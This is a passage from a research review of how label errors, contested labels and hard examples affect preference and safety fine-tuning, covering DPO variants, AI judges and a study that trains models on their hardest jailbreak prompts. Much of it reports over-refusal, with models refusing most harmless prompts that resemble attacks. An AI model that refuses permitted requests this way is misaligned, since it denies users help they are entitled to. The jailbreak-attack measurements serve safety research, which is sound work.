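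Preference data has similar disagreements, and most of them have little to do with mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual votes behind two datasets of mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The paper counts a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

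They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have more than one reason.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
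| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |

Refusals were a common source of disagreement in MultiPref but not in HelpSteer2. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmless data, but even there, annotators disagreed more often about how to refuse than whether to. For example, some may prefer a short refusal, while others prefer one that corrects the user's assumption or suggests where to get help. These comparisons are based on small samples, and the three researchers who sorted the disagreements agreed only moderately, so small differences between categories mean little.

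About 5% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on, or roughly 2% of all its pairs, contained one response that complied and one that refused. Contested refusals may therefore be uncommon in general preference data. They are presumably far more common in datasets built around borderline requests, which developers are likely to use to reduce over-refusal.

Reward models trained on contested labels tend not to reflect the disagreement in their scores. Zhang and colleagues combined the annotators' votes on each pair of responses in HelpSteer2, then trained a reward model to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. The predicted gap between the two responses averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. Training a language model with these rewards would push it toward one side of a dispute nearly as strongly as toward a response that everyone liked.

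Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap in predicted reward could identify pairs of responses that strongly divided annotators. They used a score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on majority labels or on every individual vote. Models that predicted a range of rewards did better, scoring up to 0.65.

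### Organizations draw the line in different places

An example can also be contested because different companies would label it differently. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology research prompts in May 2026. The prompts came in sets of three, and each set described the same protein-design task with three different targets. In one set, the task was to design a protein that binds to the target, and the targets were a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin subject to special US controls.

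Outright refusals ranged from 0.1% for one model to 94.6% for another. A model's provider predicted how often it refused, but the provider's region did not, although the sample included only one European model. Three models failed to refuse some of the 15 additional prompts that Weidener and colleagues thought every model should refuse.

These differences don't come only from training labels. Anthropic's models had much higher odds of refusing than the others, but 99.8% of their outright refusals fell under the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues infer from this that the refusals came from how Anthropic provides access to its models, not from the models' case-by-case reasoning. A safety filter outside the model could have this effect. The results still show that organizations accept very different outcomes for the same request, so a label copied from one company's model could be wrong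 under another company's policy.

Even a single written policy leaves room for disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) created more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. They then had three AI judges check 5,000 responses from OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of the responses, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses.

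Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights. Sometimes the rules conflicted. If a request could serve legitimate research but also carried some risk, answering broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions, so neither "answer" nor "refuse" would be a correct label. Such conflicts are probably less common in ordinary data, since these requests were designed to produce them.

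### AI judges as the standard of correctness

Several of these error rates depend on the reliability of an AI judge. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 200 responses, 100 that it had labeled safe and 100 that it had labeled unsafe. Two of the researchers labeled the responses without seeing the judge's labels and settled their disagreements. The judge's labels matched theirs on 93% of the responses. In 13 of the 14 mismatches, the judge had labeled a harmful response safe.

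The judge is accurate enough to establish that most preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe, since occasional missed harm would make 82.2% an underestimate, but it is not accurate enough to measure rare errors. The calculated share of inverted pairs was 0.3% in one collection and 1.8% in the other, and a judge that makes a few mistakes per hundred responses could produce or hide that many. If the same error rate applied to the screened data, about 13% of the preferred responses that the judge called safe would be harmful. But the check used model responses to harmful test prompts, so the rate may well differ for the ordinary requests in HH-RLHF.

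The choice of judge also affects which labels count as wrong. On the same 200 responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the human labels 91% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed 82% of the time. Sonnet 5 may have applied a different standard from the two researchers rather than been worse at recognizing harm. Because the researchers gave each response a single agreed label, the labels don't show whether they initially disagreed on any of them.

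AI judges also tend to pick a winner even when people are divided. *Diverging Preferences* tested a judge on the MultiPref data, and it named a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which annotators were divided and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed. When people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, it favored compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. In another benchmark, it chose the compliant response in all 21 disputes of this kind. A developer who used such a judge to correct safety labels could turn contested refusals into confident "answer" labels, and a judge with a stricter policy could turn contested answers into confident "refuse" labels.

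Using the same judge or the same annotators for both training and testing can hide their errors. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to screen their training pairs and to score the trained models, so any kind of harm it fails to recognize could pass both checks.

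## Do hard preference pairs help or hurt alignment training?

Experiments with preference pairs are more like safety fine-tuning than experiments with photographs are, because they involve training chat models with methods that safety developers also use. In most of them, the hardest pairs hurt training, but in one set of experiments, training on the hardest tenth of pairs worked better than training on a random tenth.

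### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues argue that a correctly labeled pair can still do harm if it is too difficult for the model. To measure difficulty, they randomly split the data into halves three times and train a model on each half. A pair's difficulty is its average loss under the three models that did not train on it.

The ranking is fairly stable. In a separate check, they trained four models on ten random subsets each and recorded when each run learned to rank each of 300 test pairs correctly. The runs learned the pairs in much the same order, and that order had a correlation of 0.92 or higher with the loss-based ranking for every model.

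The main experiment used two datasets and models from four families (Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs, and a cleaner dataset from the company Argilla has about 7,000. For every model and both datasets, training on only the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla) beat training on all the pairs in random order. When models were trained on all the pairs from easy to hard, performance rose at first, then fell once training reached the difficult pairs. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

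Gao and colleagues used this result to develop Selective DPO, a method that trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, and the length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard is a similar test with 500 harder prompts.

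| Model | Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 16 points for Mistral and nearly 10 for Llama. The length-controlled gains were smaller, at 12 and 7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses. They also took the scores for plain DPO from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

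*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to suspect that longer responses explain some of Selective DPO's gains. In its tests, judged by GPT-4.1, Selective DPO raised Llama 3 8B's raw win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate slipped from 9.4% to 8.9%. With Argilla's pairs, the raw win rate fell from 12.2% to 5.2%. The controlled comparisons by Gao and colleagues still suggest that the hardest pairs hurt, but how much dropping them helps is uncertain.

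Dropping hard pairs also lowered Mistral's score on a test of school mathematics, from 30.4% after plain DPO to 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues say this happened because the method had discarded many of the mathematical pairs and because the model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%.

### Larger models can use harder pairs

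Gao and colleagues tested whether difficulty depends on the model by training Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla's pairs, in order from easy to hard. They estimated that win rates peaked after training on the easiest 64% of the pairs for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion.

The smallest model got worse after 64% of the data, while the largest got worse only after about 81%. This is the paper's best evidence that capacity matters, because a wrong label is just as wrong for a large model as for a small one. If wrong labels were the only cause, both models should have got worse at about the same point. The difference suggests that around 17% of the pairs were too difficult for the small model for some other reason. The last 19%, which hurt even the largest model, could still contain many errors. A larger model might also tolerate wrong labels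 better. The experiment covered only one model family and one small dataset.

Examples from the dataset are consistent with a mixture of causes. Gao and colleagues looked at three pairs near the 60% mark, where Mistral's performance began to decline. All three had correct labels but required particular skills, such as adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino.

In one of the three hardest pairs, the user asks for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response only supplies it, while the preferred response adds a long, unrequested description of the route. In another, the user asks a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets. The rejected response is simply "Yes", and the preferred one is an excited, childlike ramble. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response has that childlike style. A model that has learned from those pairs to avoid the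 style will have a high loss on a pair whose preferred response uses it, much as with the teacher's mislabeled pair.

### Are the hard pairs mislabeled?

Gao and colleagues describe the most difficult preference pairs as "likely mislabeled", different in style from the rest of the data, or conceptually complex. But they conclude that label errors are not the main reason hard pairs hurt alignment training.

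In their first test of this, they sorted Argilla's pairs by difficulty, reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and trained Mistral on the result. Performance still fell when the model reached those pairs. But reversing every label can help only if more than half are wrong. Suppose that 30% of the hardest 2,800 pairs have wrong labels and all other labels are correct. Reversing them corrects 840 labels and corrupts 1,960, so the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset rises from 12% to 28%. The test is good evidence that most of the hard pairs are not mislabeled, but it can't show whether the mislabeled minority causes much of the harm.

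It also can't detect contested pairs. If annotators are evenly divided between two responses, neither label is correct, and reversing it changes nothing.

The second test used a reward model to find and correct suspected errors in UltraFeedback before running DPO. This raised the win rate from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama. This test is more informative because it changes only the labels that look wrong. The small gains suggest that the errors this reward model could recognize were not the main problem. But a reward model can miss the same errors as whoever produced the labels. Asking people to check the hardest pairs and correcting only the confirmed errors would have been a stronger test.

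Gao and colleagues also found that mixing random pairs into every batch did not prevent the decline, so a sudden change in the data was probably not responsible. Raising or lowering the learning rate did not prevent it either.

Label errors may also have contributed to the harm, since difficult pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which earlier researchers had found to contain mislabeled pairs, than in Argilla's cleaner collection. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two datasets also differ in size and Gao and colleagues trained on them with different learning rates. Overall, the results support the view that limited capacity explains much of the harm, though label errors could explain a good part of the rest.

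### More or less weight on misranked pairs

Selective DPO removes hard pairs altogether. FocalPO keeps every pair and changes its weight. Liu and colleagues designed it to reduce the influence of pairs that the model ranks opposite to the label. Its loss applies the Blurry Loss formula, −p^γ log p, to DPO's p, and they set the constant γ to 0.05. The gradient weight is

(1 − p) × p^γ × (1 + γ log p)

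The first factor is DPO's own weight. The other two are close to 1 when the model agrees with the label and shrink as p approaches zero. Liu and colleagues compared FocalPO with ordinary focal loss at g = 1, which instead emphasizes misranked pairs. The table gives the weights these formulas produce at different margins.

| Margin | DPO | FocalPO | Emphasis on misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
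| −3 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

FocalPO's weight is a bell-shaped function of the margin. Liu and colleagues describe the peak as close to zero, but with γ = 0.05 it is at a margin of about −2.2, so mildly misranked pairs still get the most weight. FocalPO therefore reduces DPO's emphasis on badly misranked pairs but does not reverse it.

Emphasizing misranked pairs did worse than plain DPO, while FocalPO, which does the opposite, did better. This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches in preference training, but they differ greatly in how strongly they reweight pairs. The version that emphasizes misranked pairs may have done worse because, like focal loss in general, it works mainly by shrinking the weight of pairs the model already ranks correctly.

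| Model | Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 47.5% | 48.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | 47.5% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | FocalPO | 49.8% | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 18.6% | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 21.4% | 21.5% | 17.0% |
| Mistral 7B | FocalPO | 20.1% | 22.5% | 17.1% |

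SimPO, another variant of DPO, drops the reference model and adjusts for length. FocalPO beat DPO on every measure, but most gains were about 2 points or less. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 48%, chance alone can move a score by almost 2 points. The exception is Llama's length-controlled win rate, which was 6.5 points higher with FocalPO. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many of the misranked pairs had wrong labels, so the results do not show whether FocalPO works by ignoring labeling errors or by ignoring pairs the model cannot learn.

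### DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs

Liu and colleagues built FocalPO on an earlier finding that DPO makes little progress on misranked pairs despite the weight it gives them. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF for five passes and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. They counted a pair as misranked if the model gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that were misranked at the start. It had mostly increased the margins of pairs it already ranked correctly. It made substantial corrections only long after it had begun to overfit.

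DPO measures progress relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log probability is higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one by c. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on it is at most −log σ(βc). If β is 0.1 and c is 50, a plausible gap between two long responses, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.007. By then the margin is 5 and the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so DPO largely stops training on the pair before the order changes.

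This finding supports FocalPO less than it seems to, because the two papers define misranked pairs differently. FocalPO gives less weight to pairs with a negative margin relative to the reference model. Every margin is zero when training starts, so no pair is misranked by FocalPO's definition at that point, even if the model strongly prefers the rejected response.

This result is partly reassuring about wrong labels. If a model prefers to answer the teacher's question and a mislabeled pair favors a refusal, DPO may well stop before it reverses that preference. Training can still make the refusal more likely, even if the answer remains more probable. The small models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained refused many safe prompts after both fine-tuning and DPO.

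### When hard pairs help

The main evidence in favor of hard pairs comes from Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They score each pair with a model that has already been through preference training, keep the 10% with the smallest margins, and train a different model on those pairs. The table gives the length-controlled win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after DPO.

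| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the hardest tenth of preference pairs beat training on a random tenth by about 1 point on each dataset and at least roughly matched training on the full data. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but all four favor the hardest pairs. Length alone probably doesn't explain the advantage. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the Skywork data, the models trained on the hardest tenth reached 75.9% accuracy on a standard benchmark, compared with 73.0% for the longest tenth and 71.9% for a random tenth.

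Qi and colleagues' argument for small margins assumes that the labels are right. DPO gives pairs the most weight when their margin is negative, but the argument excludes that case as undesirable and considers only margins of zero or more, where the closest pairs have the most influence. Their selection rule still includes negative margins. It ranks pairs from the lowest margin upward, so the pairs selected first include any where the scoring model rates the rejected response well above the preferred one.

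Those pairs may have affected the SHP results. A reward model trained on the hardest 10% of SHP reached 70.6% accuracy, but one trained on the hardest 5% reached only 62.8%. The smaller set still had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback selection that produced 73.3%, so a shortage of data probably does not fully explain the drop. Wrong labels among the very hardest pairs would produce this pattern, but Qi and colleagues did not test a random 5% or check the labels, so this explanation remains an inference.

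Pang and colleagues used hard pairs for supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. They called a pair hard if its two responses had nearly equal quality ratings, and found that DPO did worse on such pairs than on pairs with a clear winner. One suspected reason is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar. They therefore ran DPO on the clearer pairs, then fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses from the hardest pairs, about a tenth of the data. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%.

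Supervised fine-tuning suits pairs with two good responses, since either one is worth imitating. It would not protect a model from a wrong refusal in the data, because the model would learn to imitate that refusal.

### Why the results differ

A preference pair can count as hard if its margin is near zero or strongly negative. A margin near zero means the model barely favors either response, so it can still learn from the pair. A strongly negative margin means the model strongly favors the response labeled worse, and the label may be wrong. Gao and colleagues discard both kinds, while Qi and colleagues keep both. *Aligning Medical Vision Language Models at the Capability Boundary* (2026) separates them by giving the most weight to examples at p = 0.5 and none at either extreme.

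The studies also make different comparisons. Gao and colleagues test whether removing the hardest pairs improves on the full dataset, while Qi and colleagues test which tenth of the data is best when a developer can use only that much. Both findings can be true if training on the easiest pairs soon adds little, the very hardest pairs mislead the model, and those in between are the most useful.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the update from each training pair matched the update that would improve performance on 3,000 validation pairs. They divided 5,000 training pairs into thirds by this score and continued training two small models on each third. The lowest third, which they consider likely to be noisy or ambiguous, made the models worse at ranking new pairs. The highest third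 led to overfitting, and the middle third gave steady improvement. The score does not directly measure difficulty, but pairs with low margins tended to score low.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another, which is a further reason that results conflict. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model improved less when they ordered its training pairs by difficulty for a 3-billion-parameter model than when they used its own difficulty ranking. Qi and colleagues, however, got similar results from three different scoring models, so it is still unclear how much it matters to match the ranking to the model.

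Hard pairs may also be less harmful than some of these comparisons suggest. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that training on pairs with small reward margins worked poorly, but no type of pair it tested left a model worse than it was before DPO.

### From helpfulness to refusals

These experiments mostly measured general helpfulness, and none measured how often a trained chat model wrongly refused harmless requests. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard consist largely of ordinary instructions, so a model could learn to refuse the teacher's question and others like it with almost no effect on its win rate.

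Qi and colleagues' reward models provide the closest evidence on safety. On the safety part of their benchmark, training on the hardest tenth of each of the four datasets beat training on the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.3 points. This counts against any general claim that hard pairs damage safety training. But the benchmark tests whether a reward model scores the better of two written responses higher, and Qi and colleagues did not vary the number of wrong labels.

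Safety pairs are also likely to be hard for different reasons than pairs in general data. Many hard pairs in general data contain two similar responses or require a skill that the model lacks. A refusal and a full answer are rarely similar, and most chat models can write either one. When a model strongly disagrees with the label on such a pair, the cause is more likely to be a wrong label, a contested policy or a rare exception than a lack of skill. Emphasizing hard pairs may therefore be riskier in safety data than it was in these experiments. But dropping them could remove the picric acid question along with the errors, much as Selective DPO removed the mathematics.

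## What happened when models were safety-tuned on their hardest prompts?

Gupta and colleagues measured how often a chat model refuses harmless requests after training on its hardest examples, which the preference-pair experiments did not measure. They attacked two models with thousands of prompts, then fine-tuned each model on the prompts that had worked most often against it. Afterwards, attacks rarely succeeded, but the models refused most harmless prompts that looked like attacks. Training on a random half of the same pool of prompts caused nearly as many of these refusals, so the hardness of the examples can explain only a small part of them.

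### How the study found hard prompts

Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 prompts listed as harmful in WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts meant to get past a model's safety training, often by wrapping a request in a role-play or a hypothetical. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A response counted as harmful if at least two of three AI classifiers (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) flagged it. A prompt's hardness was the share of its 64 responses that counted as harmful.

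About half of the prompts never drew a harmful response, so the model had no failure to learn from. A few drew only harmful responses (5 for the 8B model and 8 for the 3B model), so it had no safe response to imitate. Gupta and colleagues dropped both groups, which left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. For each remaining prompt, they randomly picked one of the model's own unflagged responses as the target and used the same one in every run.

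Much of this pool was not very hard. The cutoff for the hardest half was 6 flagged responses out of 64 for the 8B model and 8 out of 64 for the 3B model, so it included prompts the models had handled safely about nine times in ten. Only a tenth of the 8B model's pool had a hardness of 60% or more.

The study compared five training sets:

- Hard: the hardest half of the pool, starting with the hardest prompt
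- Random: a random half of the pool, in random order
- Control: the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, with the model's own responses
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard set, alternating one for one with adversarially framed benign prompts
- Random-Mixed: the Random set, alternating with the same benign prompts

The benign prompts also came from WildJailbreak. For each one, the target was a response that WildGuard did not classify as a refusal.

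### Fewer successful attacks, many more refusals

The table gives results on WildJailbreak's test prompts. "Refusal" is the share of adversarially framed benign prompts that the model refused.

| Training set | 8B: attack success | 8B: refusal | 3B: attack success | 3B: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
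| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training the 8B model on the Hard set cut attack success from 11.5% to 2.1% and raised refusal from 22.4% to 83.8%. The damage extended to harmless prompts with no adversarial framing, where refusal rose from 4.5% to 32.0% for the 8B model and from 5.1% to 55.1% for the 3B model.

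WildGuard was the only classifier used to identify refusals, but its errors are unlikely to explain changes this large. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which tests defenses against attacks of this kind, WildGuard's labels matched a human annotator's on 525 of 540 responses. Agreement was about as high on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

### How much of the damage came from hardness?

Refusal rose by 61 points when the 8B model trained on the Hard set and by 56 points when it trained on the Random set. On the 3B model, the Random set raised refusal slightly more than the Hard set on one test and slightly less on another. Most of the over-refusal therefore came from what the two sets had in common, which was that every prompt was an attack with a safe response as its target. A model could lower its loss by refusing anything that looked like an attack, and no example penalized it for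 doing so. Fine-tuning alone was a minor factor, since the Control set raised refusal by only 10 points on the 8B model and 3 on the 3B model.

The mixed sets support this explanation. They only added benign prompts, without changing any adversarial prompt or target, yet refusal on the 8B model fell by 35 points with the Hard prompts and by 49 with the Random ones.

The choice of adversarial prompts mattered more once benign prompts were included. Gupta and colleagues measured refusal on two sets of adversarially framed benign prompts, one from WildJailbreak and one from a related collection, WildGuardMix. Hard-Mixed produced more refusals than Random-Mixed on both, by 19 and 11 points for the 8B model and by 14 and 18 points for the 3B model. It also lowered attack success by a further 2.8 and 3.4 points. On plain harmless prompts, the difference in refusals was small and went in opposite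 directions for the two models.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on the hardest prompts makes a model more likely to refuse anything that looks like an attack, while training on the wider range of prompts in the Random set helps it make finer distinctions. They attribute any difference in results to which half of the pool each set contains, but the order of the prompts also differed. The Hard set ran from hardest to easiest, the reverse of the order some safety researchers use. Because the learning rate fell during training, the hardest prompts had the largest updates. The two sets also overlap, since a random half of the pool contains about half of the hardest prompts. Comparing the Hard set with the easiest half might have shown a larger gap.

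Each training set had only one run, with one random seed. Gupta and colleagues tested the Control run at two points in training, which gives a rough idea of how much the figures drift. On the 3B model, its attack success rose from 11.8% to 15.7% between those points, more than the 3.4-point difference between Hard-Mixed and Random-Mixed. Its refusal rates on adversarially framed benign prompts changed by at most about 4 points on either model. The over-refusal gap is well above that and has the same direction in all four comparisons, so it is the more reliable of the two findings.

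The comparison is also uneven because Hard-Mixed ended up safer than Random-Mixed. Lu and colleagues found that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless lookalikes rise together as safety training proceeds, so some of the extra over-refusal may have come with the drop in successful attacks. A rough calculation can adjust for this difference. If a developer sent each prompt at random to either the Random or the Random-Mixed model, in proportions that matched Hard-Mixed's attack success of 5.1%, the 8B figures imply that the combination would refuse about 58% of WildJailbreak's adversarially framed benign prompts, compared with 49% for Hard-Mixed. Hard-Mixed also does better in the same calculation on the other test set and on both sets for the 3B model.

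A Random-Mixed run with slightly fewer benign prompts might do better than this crude combination. So the study shows that selecting the hardest prompts made these models more cautious, but not that it gave them a worse balance between safety and over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues similarly call the choice a trade-off.

### How judge errors enter the hardness score

The study did not add wrong labels or measure how many there already were. Whether wrong labels contributed to the over-refusal depends on how they could get into the Hard set, and they would do so less directly than if hardness were measured by loss.

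Suppose WildJailbreak wrongly lists a harmless prompt as harmful. The prompt asks the model to play an old chemist who warns an apprentice which cleaning products never to mix. The model plays the chemist 64 times, the judges correctly flag none of the responses, and the prompt drops out because its hardness is zero. So a mislabeled prompt can enter the pool only if the judges also make a mistake.

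If the judges' majority verdict wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 64 responses is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. But the expected number is only 0.64, and a prompt needs 6 to reach the 8B model's hardest half, which has a chance of about 1 in 20,000. Ranking by the share of flagged responses therefore puts harmless prompts with occasional false alarms at the easy end, where Hard leaves them out and Random includes about half of them. They would do little harm anyway, since the target would be one of the model's other responses to a harmless question, and most of those are helpful answers.

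The study's counts suggest that random false alarms were rarer than 1%. Among prompts with no truly harmful responses, a 1% rate would make prompts flagged exactly once about 65% as common as those never flagged, and real failures would only raise that ratio. On the 8B model, about 466 prompts had one flag and 2,607 had none, a ratio of 18%. If the false-alarm rate was the same for every prompt, it can't have been much above 0.3%. At that rate, a prompt with no truly harmful responses would have about a one in six chance of entering the pool.

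Judges can also make the same mistake repeatedly on one prompt. Suppose they mistake the chemist's warning for instructions and flag it every time. If the model gives the warning in 40 of 64 responses and refuses in the other 24, the prompt has a hardness of 63% and is in the hardest tenth of the pool. Only the refusals go unflagged, so the training target is a wrong refusal. The table shows how the outcome depends on the kind of error.

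| Judges' behavior on the chemist prompt | Flagged responses | Place in the pool | Likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 of 64 | Excluded | None |
| One chance false alarm | 1 of 64 | Easy end | Helpful answer |
| Flag every warning; model gives it 40 times | 40 of 64 | Hard end | Refusal |
| Flag every warning; model always gives it | 64 of 64 | Excluded | None |

The danger is thus greatest for benign prompts that the model already sometimes refuses and that the judges consistently misread. Adversarially framed prompts probably include many of these, because the untrained 8B model refused 22.4% of the benign ones.

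A majority vote protects against errors that the judges do not share. If three judges each wrongly flag 5% of harmless responses independently, a majority wrongly flags only 0.7%. If all three make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 5%. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared many safety classifiers on responses to a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. WildGuard had an F1 score of 75%, MD-Judge 77% and Llama Guard 3 71%. The judges evidently make many errors on such responses, although F1 does not separate false alarms from missed harm or measure how often the judges err on the same response.

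Two papers give reason to expect some consistent errors. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), WildGuard tended to flag harmful intent or wording even when a response did not complete the harmful task. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reviews audits in which the style of a response and unfamiliar kinds of data changed how often safety judges erred. Such errors would depend on the prompt's framing, so they would recur across its responses.

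Missed harm creates the opposite problem, which is also concentrated in the hardest prompts. Suppose the judges miss 5% of harmful responses and make no false alarms. If a prompt draws harmful responses 80% of the time, about 17% of its unflagged responses are harmful, and the model has the same chance of training on one as its "safe" target. For a prompt that draws them 5% of the time, the chance is about 0.3%. The Hard set still cut attack success to 2.1%, so such targets were probably too few to outweigh the good ones.

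Errors by the judges could therefore have added wrong refusals to the Hard set, but nobody has checked the targets. The wrong refusals would also have to be numerous or influential to explain a gap of 11 to 19 points. Several other mechanisms could cause over-refusal even if every label were correct.

### Harmless wording that the model learns to refuse

A harmful prompt usually contains a lot of harmless text. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as real users. The right label is "refuse", but training on this prompt also links refusal with harmless cues such as "can you help me" and "create a video", which the paper calls refusal triggers.

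One experiment used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts so that only the harmless content remained. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3 that had most of its safety training removed. Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training only on harmful prompts and refusals, it refused all of them. When ordinary instructions made up 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% for looser rewrites that had lost several of the original details, which suggests that refusals spread more to prompts that were more similar to the harmful ones.

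The choice of benign data mattered more than the amount. Xue and colleagues combined the same harmful prompts with either about 22,000 ordinary instructions or 248 benign examples built from the triggers.

| Benign training data | Refusal of ordinary requests (Koala) | Refusal of harmless lookalikes (OR-Bench-Hard) | Attack success (SorryBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
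| About 22,000 ordinary instructions | 57.2% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 examples matched to triggers | 21.1% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but somewhat raised the attack success rate, much as mixing did for Gupta and colleagues. Over-refusal stayed well above its starting level. The size of the effect may not carry over to milder training recipes, because the model trained with ordinary instructions also refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount them.

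Refusal triggers are a plausible explanation for Gupta and colleagues' main result. The role-play and hypothetical framings in WildJailbreak are harmless, but in the Hard and Random sets they appear only on harmful prompts. The mixed sets also contain benign prompts with the same framings, which the model should answer, so the framing no longer predicts refusal. Gupta and colleagues chose these benign prompts over ordinary ones for this reason, but did not test a mix with ordinary prompts.

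Triggers might also explain part of the gap between Hard-Mixed and Random-Mixed. If prompts are hard because their framing is elaborate and persuasive, the hardest half of the pool would contain the strongest triggers. This is a conjecture, since nobody has compared the framings of the hard and easy prompts.

### Gradients that favor refusal

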